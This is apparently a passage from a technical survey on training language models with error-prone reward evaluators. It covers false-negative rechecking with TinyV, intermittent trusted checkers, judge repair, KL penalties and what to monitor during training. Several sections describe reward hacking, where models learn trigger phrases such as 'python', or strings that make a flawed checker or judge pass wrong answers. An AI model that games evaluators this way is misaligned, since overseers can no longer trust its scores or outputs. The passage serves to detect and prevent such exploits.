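If an evaluator errs mostly in one direction, a designer can recheck only that kind of verdict. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 mathematics answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, also called TinyV, to recheck such rejections. Using it added only 6% to the cost of training. Cai and colleagues also used TinyV for the second opinions in their experiments.

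Early in training, the original checker found no correct response to about 50% of the problems. Larger language models reviewed the same responses and found no correct one for only 35% of the problems. The checker's false negatives therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of the problems.

TinyV raised the average accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 2.6 and 2.8 points across four test sets. Most of the improvement came from a set that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The average gains on the other three sets were 0.2 and 1.6 points, but the original checker graded those sets and may have rejected some of the answers that the models learned to give when trained with TinyV.

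Because TinyV can only turn a rejection into a pass, it can add false positives but never remove them. Suppose the original checker passes no wrong answers but rejects 20% of right ones, and TinyV recovers 90% of those rejected right answers. J then rises only if TinyV accepts fewer than 18% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. Even a low rate could be dangerous if one phrase always makes TinyV accept a wrong answer.

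In proof search, a designer could run a second, longer search on claims that time out. Lean checks any proof the search finds, so the extra time would not create false positives about the formal statement. In chess, overrated moves are often the bigger danger, so it makes more sense to recheck the moves that pass. If 28% of moves pass and a deeper search takes ten times as much compute as the normal one, rechecking them brings the total to 3.8 times the original compute, compared with ten times for using the deeper search on every move.

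### Occasional access to a trusted evaluator

Egashira and colleagues tested whether a model needs accurate rewards at every step. In their arithmetic task, they alternated between the checker with planted errors and one that was always right. When the errors would otherwise have made learning plateau, using the accurate checker once every 10 steps was enough that learning was only delayed. When the errors would have caused a collapse, the same schedule postponed it only slightly, and preventing it required the accurate checker every second step.

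In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed checker then passed every response, so the steps that used it produced no updates and the models learned only from the accurate checker. If that happens early in a 500-step run with accurate rewards every 10th step, only about 50 steps update the model. Training on only those 50 accurately rewarded steps would show whether the flawed checker contributed anything.

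In chess, the closest equivalent would be to score an occasional step with a much deeper search. If that search takes 100 times as much compute as the usual one, using it every 10 steps multiplies the compute for scoring by about 11, and using it every second step multiplies it by about 50. The deeper search would also share some of the engine's errors, so it should help less than the accurate checker did.

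### Repairing the evaluator

Repairing the evaluator removes an error at its source and can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sample programs per problem to predict which weak test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Wrong answer keys also need repair, since rechecking the labels was the only remedy in the survey that worked on them.

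Repairing an evaluator fixes only the errors that someone has found. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language-model judge on strings that had fooled it. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs with the repaired judge collapsed. But a new search still found strings that the repaired judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The chess puzzle filters and the retrained versions of KataGo had the same weakness.

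### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty can be used without information about the evaluator's errors, but it does little to separate right answers from exploits. In the long run, training with the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. A right answer and an exploit that earn the same reward on the same prompt therefore end up with the same probability ratio they had before training.

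Suppose an exploit, meaning a wrong response that always passes the evaluator, makes up 1% of the model's output on a prompt. If right answers make up 20%, the exploit will end up as about 1 in 21 accepted responses. On a harder prompt, where right answers make up 0.1%, it will be 10 in 11. A larger coefficient slows the growth of both kinds of response but leaves these ratios unchanged. In practice, an exploit that is rewarded on hard prompts may also spread to easy ones, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

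The evidence for early stopping is indirect. In the train problems, stopping near step 250, when the true and measured rewards diverged, would have kept most of the real progress and avoided most of the shortcuts, but only a trusted measure could have shown when to stop. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy can also be a mistake, because accuracy sometimes recovers, as Qwen's did when the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time.

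### Why a more accurate evaluator may not train a better model

Designers usually choose an evaluator by testing it on a fixed set of responses, but better results on that test often bring only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker yet improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, combining rules with a model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

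If the errors are random, a modest improvement to the evaluator mainly saves time. When GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, raising J from 0.80 to 0.95 makes each update about 19% larger, but this may hardly change the result of a long run. Correcting some errors also has no effect on training. For example, a deeper search may make every score more accurate but leave the engine's ranking of the proposed moves unchanged.

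A fixed test also contains few of the responses that the policy will learn to write. A network that scores reasoning steps can lose accuracy as training changes the policy, and a judge with high average accuracy may still accept a particular phrase every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a fine-tuned judge whose reward began to diverge from the true reward near step 450, even though model-based judges had been more accurate than rules on fixed data.

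Accuracy can still matter a great deal when the evaluator is poor. In one study in the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best true reward of 0.704, and one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871.

### What to measure during a run

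As in the tests for overfitting, the most useful measurement is the gap between the measured reward and a trusted one. The designer can recheck a random sample of the responses that the trainer has just used, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so the only extra work is the trusted scoring. If the evaluator misjudges 10% of responses, the gap measured on 400 rechecked responses has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a rise of five points between two checks would probably be real.

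Other measurements can help identify the cause:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | It rises during training | The model has found a trigger |
| False-negative rate | It rises during training | The model is using formats that the evaluator rejects, or making claims that are harder to prove |
| Groups in which every response fails | Many contain right answers | False negatives are removing the training signal |
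| Groups in which every response passes | Their share jumps while the trusted reward stays flat | One trick works on most prompts |
| Phrases, formats or kinds of move in rewarded responses | One quickly becomes common | It may be a trigger, especially if those responses are often wrong |
| Problems solved at least once in many attempts | The share falls while single-attempt accuracy rises | The model is losing variety |

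Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the two error rates separately on the policy's own responses, at least at the start and end of training. They also advise against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training. The puzzle generator, for example, kept its entropy high by crowding the board with pieces.

The designer should decide before the run what counts as a warning and how to respond. One rule might be to pause when the gap between the evaluator's scores and the trusted measure has grown by five points on two checks in a row. The designer would then read the responses that the evaluator accepted and the trusted measure rejected. If they share a feature, the evaluator needs repair, and training should restart from a checkpoint saved before that feature became common. The trusted measure should stay out of the reward, because a model trained on it could learn to exploit its errors too.
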